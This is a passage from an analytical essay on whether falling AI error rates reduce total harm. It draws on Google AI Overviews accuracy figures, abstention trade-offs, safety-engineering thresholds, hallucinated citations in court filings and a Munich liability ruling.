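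The searches were SimpleQA questions. According to Oumi, GPT-5 judged whether each overview contained the right answer, and Oumi's own detector judged whether the cited pages supported each claim. People then checked a small sample of the judgements. Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building such detectors, but it used the same method both times.

The share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, so the number of searches would have to grow by two-thirds to cancel the improvement. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. In a quick test of 160 queries, Spiegel Research Center's *Google AI Overviews Decoded* found overviews for 43%. If that share held for all searches and 9% of the overviews were false, Google would still show about 22 million false overviews an hour.

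Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's corrected version of the test are within about 3% of their SimpleQA scores. The objection about what people search for is stronger, because SimpleQA questions are unusually difficult and nobody outside Google knows the error rate on ordinary searches.

The overviews also became harder to check. The share of correct answers that were not fully supported by their cited pages rose from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave the wrong year and linked to three pages. One didn't mention the opening date, one was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both the right year and the wrong one. Oumi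 did not measure how many errors users noticed, but if worse citations raised the share they miss from 50% to more than 83%, that would cancel the gain in accuracy.

People may not be worse off even if a tool makes many errors in total, because they would otherwise have looked for answers in other sources, which also contain mistakes. A more accurate tool also may not attract enough extra use to cancel the improvement. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of its demonstration tasks, then let them bid for the chance to use it for a reward. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If use rises in proportion to bids and the tool keeps failing at the rate shown, cutting the failure rate from 50% to 10% raises use by 29% but reduces the number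 of failures by 74%.

Use also grows for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as Google's decision to put overviews at the top of the page. Growth in use can weaken checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity, and that acting on accepted outputs takes no less work when a model becomes more accurate.

### Users who dislike abstention

Error rates have fallen partly because models abstain more often, and Wei Xing argued in 2025 that frequent abstention would drive users away. If those users switched to a model that guesses more, a cautious model could increase the total harm.

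Suppose a developer's model gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, and extra caution would reduce this to 5%. A rival's model gives wrong answers to 20%. If a share x of users switch to the rival, the average error rate is (5 + 15x)%. The change therefore reduces harm unless more than two-thirds of the users leave.

There is little direct evidence on how many would. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid less for a tool that made more mistakes, so guessing also has a commercial cost. But the tool never abstained, so the bids don't show whether people would rather have a wrong answer or none. Google released Gemini 4 Argon despite its frequent abstentions on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that the company did not expect caution to ruin the product. Ordinary users ask easier questions than those in the benchmark, so they would see fewer abstentions.

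Xing's concern is another reason to let the confidence threshold vary between users. People who would stop using a model that replied only "I don't know" may keep using one that gives a hedged guess.

### Uses that tolerate no errors

A lower error rate can be useful even when a single mistake could kill someone. Existing safety practice does not require that errors be eliminated. Aircraft certification rules, for instance, accept a risk of catastrophic system failure if it is about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Human reviewers make errors too, as the people who missed half the targets in the labelling experiment show.

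Safety engineers set a very low limit on failures and use several safeguards to meet it. Suppose a hospital will accept no more than one wrong dose in a million. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 doses, an independent check that misses one error in 1,000 is just good enough. If the model is wrong once in 2,000, the check can miss one error in 500. A lower error rate therefore helps even when the model can't meet the limit alone, provided that the model and the check fail independently. A second copy of the same model, used as the check, would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

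The objection holds for systems that act without an effective check. A model that gets one dose in 2,000 wrong makes half as many errors as one that gets one in 1,000 wrong, but both are far too unreliable to set doses on their own.

### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have kept finding invented cases in legal documents since the New York brief of 2023. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, runs *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such decisions. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

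The total keeps growing, but new cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Over roughly the same period, lawyers' use of AI grew. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If fewer errors reached the courts despite wider use, the lower error rate probably reduced harm.

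However, the recent counts are likely to rise. The database grew by 879 cases between May and November, but judging by the quarterly figures, only about 700 new decisions were issued in that time. Charlotin must therefore have added well over 100 older decisions, and he will probably add more from the latest quarters.

The database also contains only the errors that somebody caught, so the count would fall if the remaining errors were harder to find. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, but finding a misdescription means reading the decision. In February, a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false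 statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports known hallucinations in about one in 41,000 US court cases, though Clio sells software to lawyers and acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Basic checking would have prevented some of these incidents more surely than better models would. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotes that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI.

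Britain's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two non-existent cases in an extradition dispute. According to Rowe's *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*, it told the High Court that AI was the likely source but blamed the error on a lawyer's failure to verify the citations. The errors did not affect the judgment, but the CPS had to review 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court* reports that, in a later case, a CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent ruling that probably came from an AI summary in a web search.

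A firm that checks every citation against a database of real decisions will catch invented cases, however rare they become, without depending on a lawyer to stay alert. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking AI output against court records. Someone still has to read the real cases to find where the AI has misdescribed them.

### Harm to people who never asked

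Checking by users does little to protect the people a model makes false statements about. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for such statements in its AI Overviews. An overview had wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams. According to PPC Land, the court granted an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating the false claims about two companies in the same media group.

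German case law had shielded search engines from direct liability for the results they list. The court held that an overview is different because it generates new content, The Decoder reports. It also rejected Google's argument that people can check what they read for themselves. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

Improving accuracy on other questions from 85% to 91% does not help the publisher if the overview repeats the same accusation whenever someone searches for the company's name. Liability would give Google a financial reason to correct that error, even if doing so barely changed the average error rate.

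### When a lower rate reduces harm

A lower error rate reduces total harm unless increases in use, the share of errors missed and the harm per missed error together offset the improvement. If the error rate halves, total harm falls only if these three factors together grow by less than a factor of two. For example, if use grows by 20%, the share of errors missed by 30% and the harm per missed error by 10%, their combined growth is a factor of about 1.7, and total harm falls by only 14%.

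If people use the new model as much as the old one and each uncaught error does the same harm, total harm falls whenever the new model's error rate is lower than the share of the old model's answers that were uncaught errors. This is true even if everyone stops checking. In the company example, the old model was wrong 10% of the time and staff missed 20% of its errors, so 2% of its answers were uncaught errors. A new model with a 1% error rate would reduce harm even if staff checked nothing, but one with a 5% error rate would do so only if staff caught more than 60% of its errors.

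Large reductions can pass this test even when users were fairly careful. On AA-Omniscience, wrong answers fell from about 22 per 100 questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 7 with Gemini 4 Argon. On questions like those, unchecked answers from Argon would do less harm than answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro did when users caught up to two-thirds of the errors. A smaller reduction, such as the drop from 15% to 9% in AI Overviews, passes only if users had been catching less than 40% of the errors.

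The harm done by each error is the hardest part to measure. A model that stops inventing cases but still misdescribes real ones has a lower error rate, but each remaining error may do more damage because people take longer to notice it. An organisation can find out whether this is happening by having experts check a random sample of finished work, including work that nobody has flagged, and recording the damage each error caused.
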